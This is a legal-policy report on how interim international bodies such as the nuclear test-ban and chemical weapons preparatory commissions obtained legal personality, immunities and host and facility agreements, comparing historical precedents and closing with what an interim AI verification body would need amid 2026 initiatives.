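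Even with the agreement in force, members had practical problems entering the country. On 12 April 1994, seven weeks after it took effect, the executive secretary issued a note about visas for the commission's meetings. The OPCW's document index shows that he cited articles 12 to 14 of the agreement and described the steps taken. The commission had also set up a Committee on Relations with the Host Country in December 1993, open to all members, which dealt with the agreement, delegates' privileges and the buildings.

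The test-ban commission reached its agreement with Austria faster, within about four months of its founding, when its secretariat was just opening. This was possible partly because it first met in New York and moved its work to Vienna later. The chemical weapons commission began in its host city 26 days after the signatories created it, which left no time to negotiate before the first staff arrived.

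### Effect in domestic law

An agreement between a commission and its host is a treaty, and it is of little use to the commission unless local judges and officials can apply it. Under Articles 93 and 94 of the Dutch constitution, treaty provisions specific enough to bind everyone take effect once published and override conflicting statutes. An article that forbids seizure of a commission's property meets that standard, so a judge can rely on it directly. The resolution's promise of "necessary" immunities would probably have been too general, which is another reason the commission needed the agreement.

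Austrian law leads to a similar result. The National Council, the lower house of parliament, must approve any treaty that changes or supplements statutes, and the treaty must be published in the Federal Law Gazette. Courts and authorities can then apply it as law if it is precise enough. Austria published its agreement with the test-ban commission in the gazette in 1997.

In both countries approval takes time, and signing alone does not protect anyone. The Dutch agreement entered into force eleven weeks after signature. In the United Kingdom, where legislation has to come first, a commission could wait longer.

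### Why the OPCW agreement was to apply early

In 1997 the Netherlands and the commission faced the same problem. From 29 April the OPCW would exist as a new legal person, which the commission's 1993 agreement did not clearly cover. The OPCW could not sign its own agreement that day because its conference first had to meet, approve the text and appoint a director-general to sign it.

The commission provisionally approved the draft in December 1996. The approval would become final unless a delegation objected by 10 January 1997, and none did. The commission then asked the Netherlands to apply the draft provisionally from 29 April until the conference had approved it and it had entered into force.

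Without provisional application, the OPCW would still have had some protection. OPCW explains that the convention itself obliges parties without a separate agreement to grant the immunities the organization needs for its functions. But that general obligation would have left the same uncertainty as in 1993 about taxes, visas and staff ranks, just as the first inspectors were starting work. Provisional application supplied the details at once and needed only the host's consent, not new negotiations.

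The conference opened on 6 May and approved the agreement eight days later. Both sides signed soon afterwards, and it entered into force the day after each had notified the other that its legal requirements were met. The Dutch database lists no date on which the commission's own agreement ended. If that agreement remained in force, it would have helped the commission's liquidator in the event of a creditor's lawsuit.

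## What protection does a commission have outside the host state?

Outside Austria and the Netherlands, the founding texts give the commissions almost no protection, because their requests for immunities are addressed only to the host state. Neither text obliges any other signatory to admit staff, let equipment in free of duty or stop its courts from hearing a claim against the commission.

This gap in protection mattered less to the chemical weapons commission, which inspected nothing and ran no network abroad. But the test-ban commission needs monitoring facilities in 89 countries. In 1999 it called on all signatories for "cooperation and assistance", but only in accordance with their existing laws, according to CTBTO's *National Implementation Measures* (2012). A signatory whose law had no exemption for the commission could still charge duty on equipment such as a seismometer.

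The agreement with Austria, in force since 1 November 1997, has one effect abroad, as the basis in EU law for exempting the commission from value-added tax throughout the Union.

### Facility agreements

Outside its host state, the test-ban commission gets protection through facility agreements, which are treaties or less formal arrangements with individual states that host monitoring stations. By August 1998 the commission had a model agreement covering both the construction and the running of stations.

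Facility agreements also help governments that are unsure of the commission's status in their own law. CTBTO maintains that the founding resolution bound the signatories as soon as they adopted it, but acknowledges that some states may have "internal issues" with its legal nature. A state that concludes a facility agreement recognizes the commission as a legal entity and can then grant it immunities.

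The agreement with the Philippines, for example, dates from 14 April 2003 and took effect on 8 January 2004. The commission registered it and nine other agreements with the UN in 2013, and it appears in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (2019). Its opening articles closely follow the 22-article model in CTBTO's *Draft Agreement/Arrangement between the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (2022).

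The first articles concern access. The commission chooses a team for each visit, and if the government refuses individual members, the commission can propose others. At least 14 days before the team arrives, the two sides discuss its equipment and where it will enter and leave the country. The government must issue visas as quickly as possible and may inspect the equipment to check that the team needs it. The team may stay as long as the work requires, subject to local law. These rules suit the maintenance of a station that a government has agreed to host, but would be of little use for a surprise inspection.

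Article 7 of the model applies the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, with the necessary changes, to the commission, its officials and its experts. Under that convention, the UN cannot be sued unless it waives its immunity, nobody may search its property, and its officials are immune for their official acts. Article 7 covers only work under the agreement, so it protects an engineer who comes to repair a station but not a colleague who comes to speak at a conference.

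Equipment enters free of customs duty, and the commission pays no direct taxes. The government must also arrange to refund taxes included in the price of goods and services, such as value-added tax.

Under Article 10, equipment for permanent installation, such as a seismometer, becomes the government's property as soon as it enters the country. This follows from the test-ban treaty, under which host states own and operate the stations while the secretariat has authority over them. The rule can help at customs because the equipment already belongs to the government. But the commission's immunities no longer protect it. If the government disconnects the equipment, the commission can complain of a breach of the agreement but cannot reclaim it.

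The government must send the station's data to Vienna by the most direct and cheapest route, and may charge no more than the cost of the service. It must keep data and samples for at least seven days, and each side must share its data and reports on work under the agreement. The model agreement has no separate clause making the data inviolable. The 1946 convention protects documents that the UN owns or holds, so the commission's copy is probably protected once it arrives from the host state.

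The model agreement does not provide for arbitration. If talks fail, either side may ask for "advice and assistance" from the commission, which is itself a party to the agreement. The agreement lasts until the state concludes a new one with the permanent organization.

Governments have mostly kept the model's terms on immunities and tax. CTBTO's *Update to National Implementation Measures* (2022) lists 41 agreements in force in July 2022:

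- 37 apply the 1946 UN convention, and those with Spain and Ukraine apply the similar convention for the UN's specialized agencies.
- 40 exempt the commission from direct taxes, and 39 from customs duties.
- 33 provide for the refund of indirect taxes, counting Australia, which grants it by regulation.

Israel's agreement applies neither convention, and Austria's does not need to because of the headquarters agreement.

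### Stations without an agreement

According to CTBTO's *Facility Agreements*, by 2026 facility agreements were in force with 42 of the 89 host states and covered about 55 per cent of the facilities. Another nine states had signed one, and the remaining 38, including the United States, China, Germany and Japan, had not. Sri Lanka signed in 2000 and Italy in 2006, but neither agreement is in force.

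The commission has nonetheless built most of the network. By June 2025 it had certified 292 stations as meeting its technical standards (CTBTO, 2025). About 185 of the 337 planned facilities (55 per cent) are in states with an agreement in force, so at least a hundred certified stations must be in states without one.

These stations depend on the host government's consent, usually supported by an exchange of letters. The letters allowed surveys and construction to start quickly, but they vary widely, and some record little more than the government's willingness to let the secretariat begin. In 2001 one of the commission's working groups warned that it was not legally sound to keep paying a station's running costs without any legal arrangement. The commission accepted interim arrangements so that work could continue.

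Without a tax exemption, the secretariat looks for other ways to get equipment into a country. It has labelled shipments as donations to the government or as technical assistance, and has asked the UN Development Programme to help with customs. It also sends a letter transferring ownership to the host, which has sometimes persuaded a government to speed up clearance. If nothing works, the commission pays the duty and asks for a refund, which it rarely gets. Sometimes the station's operator has paid instead. Operators have also had to discard broken equipment because the host would not let the commission export it for repair, or because export would have cost too much.

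From 1998 to 2021 the commission paid 6.75 million dollars in taxes and duties, about 280,000 dollars a year, or roughly 0.2 per cent of its present annual budget. These charges are small but unfair to the other members, whose contributions in effect go to the treasuries of a few states. Customs delays are more serious, because a station waiting for a spare part may send no data. CTBTO reported delays of several months to more than a year.

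It attributed these delays to both missing agreements and missing national laws, and found that an agreement sometimes did not secure an exemption unless the host changed its tax and customs rules. It is therefore hard to tell how much a facility agreement helps by itself. The secretariat also has an interest in concluding more agreements, though the external auditor independently criticized the continuing tax payments.

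About a hundred members host no stations and so have no reason to conclude a facility agreement. These agreements also do not cover training courses or exercises, such as the one in Namibia in November 2026. For such events, the commission uses a model exchange of letters, adopted in 2000, on visas, the temporary import of equipment and compensation for damage. Each exchange covers only one event, and some governments need parliamentary approval to grant the terms. When the letters were late, the secretariat had to cancel the event at the last minute or go ahead at its own legal risk. In 2012 it proposed standing agreements for such events. Slovakia has one on training and exercises for on-site inspections.

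### Recognition in national law

Even a generous facility agreement may have no effect in a national court until domestic law recognizes the commission. The requirements vary by country.

In the United States, the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 (Title 22 of the U.S. Code) covers an organization only if the United States participates in it under a treaty, or under an Act of Congress that authorizes or funds that participation. The President must also designate the organization by executive order, and may later limit its privileges or revoke the designation.

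A designated organization can contract, own property and sue. Nobody may search or confiscate its property, and it has the same immunity from lawsuits as a foreign government. The Supreme Court narrowed that immunity in 2019, when it held in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* that organizations get the immunity foreign governments have today, which generally does not cover their commercial activities.

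Neither the chemical weapons commission nor the test-ban commission is among the current or former designated organizations listed in the Code, where the latest designation dates from January 2017. Congress has regularly appropriated money for the test-ban commission, so it could probably meet the first condition even though the Senate rejected the treaty, but it would still need an executive order.

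Earlier presidents did protect preparatory commissions. *Designating Public International Organizations Entitled to Enjoy Certain Privileges, Exemptions, and Immunities* (Truman, 1947) designated the commission preparing the International Refugee Organization, which was to help people displaced by the Second World War. The order relied on an Act of Congress that allowed the United States to take part. It protected the commission immediately and was to cover the organization once it came into existence. In August 1957 Eisenhower designated the International Atomic Energy Agency and its preparatory commission in a single order. These orders make it hard to argue that a body is ineligible for designation merely because it is temporary. Washington may have seen little need to designate the two later commissions because both had their offices in Europe.

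Under the International Organisations Act 1968, the British government can grant legal capacity and immunities to an organization to which the United Kingdom and other states belong, even if the treaty behind the organization is not in force. The government does this through an Order in Council, a form of secondary legislation, and both houses of Parliament must approve the order.

The UK government used this power to make *The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (Immunities and Privileges)* (2004), an order that gives the test-ban commission "the legal capacities of a body corporate". English judges interpreted the same phrase in the tin case. The commission is immune from suit unless it waives its immunity, and a waiver never extends to seizing its property. Staff are immune for official acts, but not for traffic offences or damage caused by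 their vehicles. A pedestrian hit by a commission car in London could therefore sue the driver, but could sue the commission only if it waived its immunity.

The order took effect on 16 June 2004, when the British facility agreement did, more than four and a half years after Britain signed the agreement. Britain seems never to have made an order for the chemical weapons commission.

A state can also protect the commission through legislation, without a facility agreement. The CTBTO lists legislation in Sweden and Thailand, neither of which has signed one. Canada had an agreement from October 1998 but made its *Order respecting Privileges and Immunities in relation to the Preparatory Commission* (1999) a year later. Australia and New Zealand also have regulations on the commission's immunities. The list depends on what governments report, and some states may not need legislation because their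 courts apply treaties directly.

Russia granted the commission legal capacity and immunities in Article 4 of its 2000 law ratifying the test-ban treaty. Putting them there is risky, because a state that revokes its ratification may repeal the whole law. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, but its separate facility agreement, in place since December 2006, does not depend on ratification.

### Travel documents and staff complaints

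Officials of the test-ban commission may travel on a UN laissez-passer, which lists the holder's privileges and immunities. The document only records immunities that a state has granted elsewhere and cannot create them. If a state has not accepted the commission's use of the document, officials may still need a national passport and a visa.

Because of the commission's immunity, an employee it dismisses in Vienna normally cannot sue it in an Austrian court. After using the commission's internal appeals, she can instead complain to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO) in Geneva. The tribunal hears staff disputes from the ILO and dozens of other organizations that have accepted its jurisdiction, including the test-ban commission and the OPCW. It can overturn a dismissal and award compensation, and its judgments are final. Staff have the same access to the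 tribunal wherever they work, including in countries that have granted no immunities.

Under the tribunal's statute, an intergovernmental organization may accept the tribunal's jurisdiction without showing that it has immunity. Any other international body must show, among other things, that a headquarters agreement gives it immunity from legal process. A body whose staff can sue in the local courts has less need of the tribunal.

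In the Klausecker case, a job applicant could use neither a local court nor the tribunal. In 2005 the European Patent Office in Munich rejected Klausecker for a job as an examiner on medical grounds, because of his disability. The office's immunity prevented him from suing in Germany, so he went to the tribunal. In Judgment 2657 of July 2007, the tribunal held that it could not hear his complaint because he had never been an official. It acknowledged that this left a legal vacuum and said it was highly desirable that the office waive its immunity or agree to arbitration.

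The office offered arbitration, and Klausecker took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights for denying him access to a court. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), that court had held that the availability of a reasonable alternative to the local courts is a material factor in deciding whether a state may uphold an organization's immunity. In 2015 the court found that the tribunal's review of its own jurisdiction and the offer of arbitration gave Klausecker a reasonable alternative, and it declared his complaint inadmissible.

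A commission with its seat in Europe has a practical reason to give its staff access to a tribunal, because a local court might otherwise refuse to uphold its immunity. It should also offer arbitration to people the tribunal cannot hear, such as rejected applicants and contractors.

### The OPCW's agreements with its member states

Since 1997 the Chemical Weapons Convention has obliged every State Party to grant the OPCW the immunities it needs, a general protection that neither commission had. Article VIII leaves the details to separate agreements with each state.

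The OPCW's preparatory commission was supposed to draft the agreements on immunities, but its members could not reach consensus on a text. The OPCW therefore has no general convention on immunities like the UN's. Its secretariat negotiates with each government from a standard draft. The OPCW lists 56 such agreements, of which 44 are in force, covering fewer than a quarter of its 193 parties.

The British agreement took effect on 28 February 2002, almost five years after the convention did. Britain had also prepared *The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (Immunities and Privileges) Order* (2001) to apply the agreement in domestic law. The United States designated the OPCW by executive order on 11 June 1997, six weeks after the convention took effect. Both governments took these steps even though the convention already obliged them to protect the OPCW.

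If a state has neither an agreement nor legislation, its courts or officials may have to decide which immunities the OPCW needs in a particular case. The secretariat considers the terms of its standard draft necessary, but a judge may disagree.

Chemical weapons inspectors have more certain protection because the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex lists their immunities. No State Party may arrest them, and their papers, samples and equipment are inviolable. The UN reprints these rules in the laissez-passer they carry on missions, so an inspector can show a border officer obligations the state has already accepted. An engineer from the test-ban commission carries the same kind of document, but the test-ban treaty is not in force. In a state without a facility agreement or relevant legislation, she must rely on customary law, whose protection is uncertain, or on the government's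 goodwill.

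## What other legal bases have interim bodies had?

Governments had used several legal forms to set up interim bodies in the nearly fifty years before they created the chemical weapons commission in 1993. Some signed a short separate treaty that took effect at once. Others adopted a conference resolution, added an annex to the main treaty or applied the treaty provisionally. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which is a permanent body, has worked for decades without a founding treaty.

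### The WHO Interim Commission

On 22 July 1946 delegates in New York signed the constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO), which was to take effect when 26 members of the United Nations had accepted it. The same day they signed a much shorter agreement, the Arrangement, to create an Interim Commission. The New Zealand Government's *World Health Organization Final Acts of the International Health Conference* (1947) reproduces both texts. The Arrangement took effect "for all signatories on this day's date", so the commission could start work before the constitution took effect.

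The Arrangement named eighteen states, including the United States, the Soviet Union, India and Liberia, and each was to appoint a person qualified in health. The other signatories had no seat. The UN paid the commission's expenses. If that money ran short, governments could make advances and later deduct them from their WHO contributions.

The commission took over much of its work from other bodies. It was to take over the health work of the League of Nations, which the UN was handling temporarily, and the duties of the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration (UNRRA) under the 1944 conventions on preventing the spread of disease. It also took on the functions of the Office International d'Hygiène Publique, but governments needed a separate protocol to transfer these because a 1907 treaty had established the office. If some members of the office had still not agreed to close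 it by 15 November 1949, the parties to the protocol were to denounce the 1907 treaty.

The commission could also consider any urgent health problem that a government raised, give advice and coordinate aid. When cholera broke out in Egypt in September 1947, it helped obtain vaccine.

The Arrangement has no clause on legal personality or immunities. The WHO's constitution covers both, but it was not yet in force. The commission had to appoint staff, negotiate with the UN and make arrangements with regional health organizations, so a lawyer who infers personality from functions would have little difficulty concluding that the commission had it.

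The Arrangement's last clause provided for immediate effect, but Australia, one of the eighteen members, signed both texts subject to its government's approval, according to the preamble of the Australian Parliament's *World Health Organization* (1947). The act received assent on 11 December 1947, when the commission had been working for more than sixteen months. New Zealand ratified the constitution and the protocol in December 1946 but did not list the Arrangement among the ratified texts, presumably because its signature was enough. Nothing suggests that Australia's condition caused trouble, but it shows that a government can undo a clause on immediate effect by signing subject to approval.

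The constitution took effect in April 1948, and the first Health Assembly met that summer. Under the Arrangement, the Assembly ended the commission by resolution and took over its property, its records and any of its staff who were needed.

### The refugee commission of 1946

The International Refugee Organization was a temporary agency set up to care for people displaced by the Second World War and help them return home or settle elsewhere. The UN General Assembly approved its constitution on 15 December 1946, together with an Agreement on Interim Measures that created a preparatory commission. To take effect, the constitution needed acceptance by fifteen states that together accounted for at least 75 per cent of the operating budget, while the interim agreement needed only eight signatures. According to the United Nations' *The International Refugee Organization*, the agreement had them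 by 31 December.

By 1 July 1947 nineteen governments had signed the constitution, but only seven had accepted it unconditionally. Those seven accounted for 65.26 per cent of the operating budget, of which the United States and Britain made up 60.5 percentage points.

The commission could not wait for the remaining acceptances, because UNRRA, which ran the camps where most of the refugees lived, was to stop on 30 June 1947. Under its founding agreement, the commission could take over the functions, assets and staff of existing refugee organizations if it was satisfied that an orderly transfer required this. In May it resolved to take on operating responsibility from 1 July. It expected to be responsible for about 880,000 people, more than four fifths of them in the occupied zones. The occupation authorities there were to provide food and other basic supplies free of charge, while the commission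 chose and directed the staff. The commission also took over the tracing of missing persons, about three million of whom had not been found.

Governments did not have to pay, but they could make advances and deduct them from their first contributions to the new organization. The UN advanced up to $250,000 to keep the commission going until the end of June. Members had difficulty paying for the larger operation so early, and the commission cut its operating budget from $151 million to $112 million and its administrative budget from $4.8 million to $3.6 million.

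The interim agreement did not address legal status. The constitution would have allowed the organization to own property, sign contracts and conclude agreements with governments, but it was not yet in force. The commission nevertheless instructed its executive secretary to conclude agreements with other refugee organizations, governments and occupation authorities. In the United States, Truman's 1947 executive order protected the commission.

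The text printed by the New Zealand Government (1947) provided for the commission to end when the organization elected its director-general. The constitution took effect in August 1948, so the commission had done the organization's main work for more than a year before the organization existed.

### The interim trade commission

The United Nations Conference on Trade and Employment, held in Havana in 1947–1948, drew up a charter for an International Trade Organization and passed a resolution creating an Interim Commission for it (ICITO). The commission's members were the governments whose delegations approved the resolution, provided they were entitled to join the organization as founders. The conference's *Resolution Establishing an Interim Commission for the International Trade Organization* lists 52 approving delegations. Governments thus became members by consenting to the resolution,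 whereas states joined the arms-control commissions by signing the relevant treaty.

An annex provided that the UN would advance the commission's funds and be reimbursed, and that governments could also make advances. The commission was to have the benefit of the 1947 convention on the immunities of UN specialized agencies "as far as possible", but officials could not apply this provision without further legislation or agreement. Under the annex, the commission would end when the International Trade Organization appointed a director-general.

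The International Trade Organization never came into being. The conditions for the charter's entry into force were not met in time, and no government deposited an acceptance with the UN, according to the United Nations' *Havana Charter for an International Trade Organization*. The United Nations' *The International Trade Organization and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* records that, as far as anyone could foresee, ICITO had finished its main task of preparing the organization's first session in 1949.

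ICITO survived because the GATT, the provisionally applied tariff agreement, had regular meetings and disputes to service but no organization of its own. The United Nations' *Interim Commission for the International Trade Organization* describes ICITO as the GATT's secretariat from 1948 on. ICITO was to end when a director-general of the International Trade Organization took office, but none ever did. It lasted until the World Trade Organization, founded in 1995, took over its work.

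ICITO is the closest parallel to the test-ban commission, which has also lasted a long time under an end clause tied to a treaty that is not in force. It also shows that member governments can give an interim body a new job without re-establishing it. ICITO's members had a strong interest in tariff talks, and nobody gained by disputing the secretariat's legal basis.

### An annex to the IAEA Statute

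The founders of the IAEA put the rules for its preparatory commission in Annex I of the Agency's Statute. The annex was part of a treaty that no state had yet ratified, so it needed another legal basis to take effect before the Statute came into force. The IAEA's *Report of the Preparatory Commission of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957) attributes the commission's creation to the conference that adopted the Statute and dates it to 26 October 1956, the day the Statute opened for signature. On that view, the conference's decision brought the annex into operation early and was close to a founding resolution.

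The commission had eighteen members, although 81 nations had approved the Statute. The annex named twelve, and the conference chose the other six: Argentina, Egypt, Indonesia, Japan, Pakistan and Peru. The provisions reprinted in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), East Germany's law gazette, allowed a UN loan to cover the commission's expenses and required it to continue until the Statute was in force, the General Conference had convened and a Board of Governors had been selected.

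The preparatory commission for the International Atomic Energy Agency had the task of writing studies, reports and recommendations. Within three days it had set up a working group of all its members, which helped to draft a programme, a staffing plan and a budget for the Agency's first year. The commission recommended that the Agency begin by helping countries plan their research, with priority for the use of radioisotopes in less developed states. It also recommended that the Agency research methods for safeguards, the checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The commission ran no programme of its own and hardly needed to, because the Statute took effect in July 1957, nine months after signature.

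### The renewable energy commission of 2009

The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) advises governments on the use of wind, solar and other renewable power. On 26 January 2009, its founding conference in Bonn adopted the *Resolution on Establishing a Preparatory Commission for the International Renewable Energy Agency* (2009). The resolution follows the pattern of the two arms-control resolutions except on money and status.

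Paragraph 5 states that the commission "shall have international legal personality", which is more direct than any other text among these precedents. The wording on national law is weaker than in Paris or New York, because the commission "may enjoy" the domestic capacity it needs, "subject to national legislation". The resolution has no clause on immunities, even for the host state, which the signatories had not yet chosen.

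All contributions were voluntary, in cash or in kind. According to an IRENA budget table, the commission needed 6.175 million dollars for 2009, including 1.425 million to build up a reserve. For 2010 it prepared an indicative scale of contributions, which suggested shares without requiring any state to pay them.

Under paragraph 11, the commission could also carry out the activities in the Statute that were needed for a preliminary implementation of the Agency's aims. The 2009 budget included money for communication, a cooperation network and first core activities.

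The Bonn conference also addressed an objection to the Paris and New York resolutions, that delegates accredited to a conference may lack authority to bind their states. IRENA required full powers from a head of state, a head of government or a foreign minister, both for signing the Statute and for adopting the resolution. The organizers applied the same rule to later signatories. IRENA's *Report of the Second Session of the Preparatory Commission* (2009) records that on 29 June seven states arrived without the original documents and at first could not sign. The commission let them sign that afternoon, just before it chose an interim director-general, on condition that they produced the originals within three months. Otherwise their signatures might be invalid.

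By the end of that day, 136 states had signed. The commission chose Abu Dhabi as the interim seat after Austria, Denmark and Germany withdrew their offers, and it appointed Hélène Pelosse of France to run the secretariat. The Statute took effect in July 2010. The commission was to last until the first Assembly had closed and a Council had been elected, which happened in 2011.

### Who paid for the law of the sea commission

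On 30 April 1982 the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea adopted a convention and a resolution creating a preparatory commission. The commission was to prepare for two institutions, an authority to regulate mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters and an international tribunal. It had the legal capacity "necessary" for its functions, wording used again in Paris ten years later, and was to end with the first session of the authority's assembly.

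The signatories did not have to finance it. Under a UN draft, the expenses fall on the UN's regular budget, subject to the General Assembly's approval, and the Secretary-General provides the secretariat. In a note also published by the UN, the negotiators explain that there was too little support for changing the existing provisions on expenses, but they recognized that the Assembly had to agree before anyone could ask it to pay.

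The advantages of this arrangement were that the commission needed no scale of contributions and that its staff, as UN staff, had immunities under the UN's convention.

It also meant that states which rejected the convention would help pay for the commission. In December 1982 the Assembly adopted a resolution that approved the financing and provided for staff in Jamaica, the authority's future seat. On 30 December President Reagan, whose government had voted against the convention and refused to sign it, announced that the United States would withhold its share of the cost. He argued that the commission was legally separate from the UN and that UN membership did not oblige a state to finance it.

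The argument has some force. Other interim bodies had also used UN money, but usually as a loan or an advance, so the members of the new organization would eventually bear the cost. The 1982 draft has no provision for repayment. In its 1962 opinion on peacekeeping costs, however, the International Court of Justice judged expenses by whether they served the UN's purposes. The UN had convened the conference, and the Assembly had decided to pay. Most lawyers would probably expect the Court to accept that decision, but no court ever ruled on it, and the sum was small. If only signatories had paid, as in Paris and New York, the objection could not have arisen.

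The commission could also register "pioneer investors" and allocate each an area in which it alone could explore, an unusual power for a preparatory body. By 1982 six consortia and one state had invested in equipment for mining metal-rich nodules on the seabed, and the negotiators granted this power in a second resolution to protect those investments until the convention was in force. India became the first pioneer investor in August 1987, seven years before the convention took effect. The United States did not accept the system and issued licences to companies under its own law, so the commission's allocations had effect only among states that recognized them.

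### Provisional application in Moscow

In November 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia signed an agreement to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. The centre would pay former Soviet weapons scientists for civilian research, because Western governments feared the scientists would otherwise sell their skills abroad. Russia's parliament did not ratify the agreement, so in December 1993 the signatories agreed on a protocol to apply it provisionally. The centre began work in March 1994.

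Unlike a preparatory commission, the centre was the planned organization itself, with the governing board, legal status and tax exemptions that the agreement provided. Western governments and Japan paid for most of the research, and Russia supplied the building. The centre financed projects on this basis for some twenty years, although Russia never ratified the agreement.

The centre's legal basis depended on Russia's willingness to stay. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave, and by the end of 2015 the centre had moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan, where the remaining parties signed a new agreement. Ratification might not have kept Russia in, since states can usually withdraw from such agreements. But because the legal basis was provisional, the Russian parliament had no part in the decision to join.

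### The OSCE, which has no founding treaty

The OSCE grew out of East–West conferences that produced the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a political declaration. Its 57 participating states take decisions by consensus, fund a regular budget and keep a secretariat in Vienna. Höbek (2020), in *Legal Personality of International Organizations*, describes the OSCE as an organization with no constituent legal instrument to determine its membership, purpose and rules. He quotes the OSCE's 2002 handbook, according to which it "has no legal status under international law" and its decisions are politically but not legally binding.

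Host states provided some legal status and immunities through their own legislation. Austria passed a law in 1993 that gave the organization's institutions in Vienna legal capacity and immunities. In December 1993, ministers meeting in Rome recommended that all participating states do the same, as far as their constitutions allowed, and the United States followed by executive order in 1996. Such laws protect the organization only in the state that passes them, and that state can amend or repeal them without the others' agreement. According to Höbek, states applied immunities inconsistently, and the resulting problems led governments to seek a common solution.

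The OSCE's participating states have not agreed on a legal basis for its personality. Experts appointed by ministers in 2006 drafted a convention on its personality, capacity and immunities. The draft failed for lack of consensus because a group of states refused to adopt it unless the OSCE received a charter at the same time. A 2007 proposal was for the OSCE to conclude a headquarters agreement with Austria instead, which would imply that it had personality. Austria was willing, but again there was no consensus. In June 2017, Austria and Poland, which hosts the OSCE's human rights office, signed such agreements. According to Höbek, both states recognized the OSCE's international legal personality by doing so.

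The OSCE is a hard case for the theory that legal personality comes from the founders' will, because for years the organization denied having legal status rather than leaving the question open. The theory that personality comes from an organization's existence and organs does not face this difficulty. Klabbers has called the OSCE the leading example of a "soft" organization.

The OSCE has operated without a founding treaty. In October 1998 it concluded an agreement with Yugoslavia on a verification mission in Kosovo, with a planned 2,000 unarmed monitors. It withdrew the monitors in March 1999, before NATO's bombing began. In 2014 Ukraine's parliament ratified a memorandum on an OSCE monitoring mission in the country. That mission ended in 2022, when Russia refused to extend the mandate.

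The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some forty states coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods, also has a secretariat in Vienna but is not based on a treaty. Any firm legal status it has there must therefore come from Austrian law or an agreement with Austria.

### Which features went with operating power

| Body | Legal basis | Who paid | Status in the founding text | Work beyond preparation | End |
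|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO Interim Commission, 1946 | Separate treaty, in force on signature | UN, with government advances | Not mentioned | Duties of older health bodies | Resolution of the first Health Assembly |
| Refugee commission, 1946 | Separate treaty, in force on eight signatures | Optional government advances, UN advance | Not mentioned | Camps, resettlement, tracing | Election of the director-general |
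| ICITO, 1948 | Conference resolution | UN advances, to be repaid | Immunities "as far as possible" | Secretariat of the GATT | Replaced by the World Trade Organization |
| IAEA commission, 1956 | Annex to the Statute | UN loan | Not mentioned | None | First conference and board |
| Law of the sea commission, 1982 | Conference resolution | UN regular budget | "Necessary" legal capacity | Registration of seabed claims | First session of the assembly |
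| Moscow science centre, 1994 | Provisional application | Mainly Western states and Japan | As in the agreement | Research grants | Moved after Russia left; new agreement |
| IRENA commission, 2009 | Conference resolution | Voluntary contributions | International legal personality | Small first programme | First Assembly and Council |
| OSCE | Political declarations | Participating states | None | Field missions | Permanent |

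The legal form of these bodies is a poor guide to what they did. The refugee commission had the largest operation and was based on a treaty in force, but the law of the sea commission allocated parts of the seabed under a resolution, and the OSCE, which had no legal founding text, sent monitors into a conflict. The wording on legal personality is an even poorer guide. IRENA's commission had the clearest clause and planned to spend 4.75 million dollars in 2009, while the refugee commission had no such clause and a budget more than twenty times as large.

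An express mandate to operate is a better guide to whether an interim body ran operations. The refugee, health, seabed and renewable energy commissions each had a provision that let them act before the main treaty was in force. The IAEA's commission only had to study and recommend, and it ran no operations. ICITO is the exception, because its main task was preparatory but its lasting work came from the GATT.

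Several of these bodies also inherited work that had to continue. UNRRA's departure set a deadline for the refugee commission, and the WHO's commission received duties under existing conventions. Governments agree more easily to keep a service running than to start a new one, which may also be why nobody insisted on settling the commissions' legal status first.

The refugee commission and the Moscow centre relied more on willing funders than on any legal duty to pay. The commission could operate on optional advances because the United States and Britain, which would bear most of the cost, had already accepted the constitution. The centre depended on a few governments that wanted the scientists to stay in their home countries.

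All eight bodies worked with the consent of whoever controlled the territory, and none could inspect a state against its will. The occupation authorities admitted the refugee commission to the camps, Russia housed the science centre until it withdrew its consent, and the OSCE's monitors went to Kosovo and Ukraine under agreements with the governments there. In Kosovo that consent came under the threat of NATO air strikes, but the OSCE itself could not compel it.

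## What would an interim AI verification body need from the law?

An interim AI verification body would need the same consent as these earlier bodies. Most of them had a signed treaty or constitution to prepare for, but the AI body would have none. By November 2026 a group of leaders had called for an institution to verify rules on AI, and other states had signed a treaty founding an AI organization in Shanghai. Neither step gave any international body the task of checking whether a government or company keeps to a limit.

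### Institutions and initiatives in late 2026

On 21 September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a joint statement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. Leaders and ministers of 21 countries signed it, as did the European Commission, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories want companies to test models before release and to give outside experts enough access to judge the risks. They also ask UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

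The statement is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds open, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign it. A body founded by the signatories alone would have no member with authority over OpenAI, Anthropic or the large Chinese developers.

According to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards, and he wants to make this the main theme of Britain's G20 presidency. The G20 includes the United States and China, but it has no legal personality or permanent secretariat, so states would still have to create a body to verify any standards it agreed.

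China has already founded an organization by treaty, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has its seat in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization for cooperation and global governance on AI. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). No G7 or EU member was among the first 29, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. Others, including Iran and Viet Nam, signed on 31 July, and the total later reached 38. Kazakhstan signed both the Shanghai agreement and the September statement.

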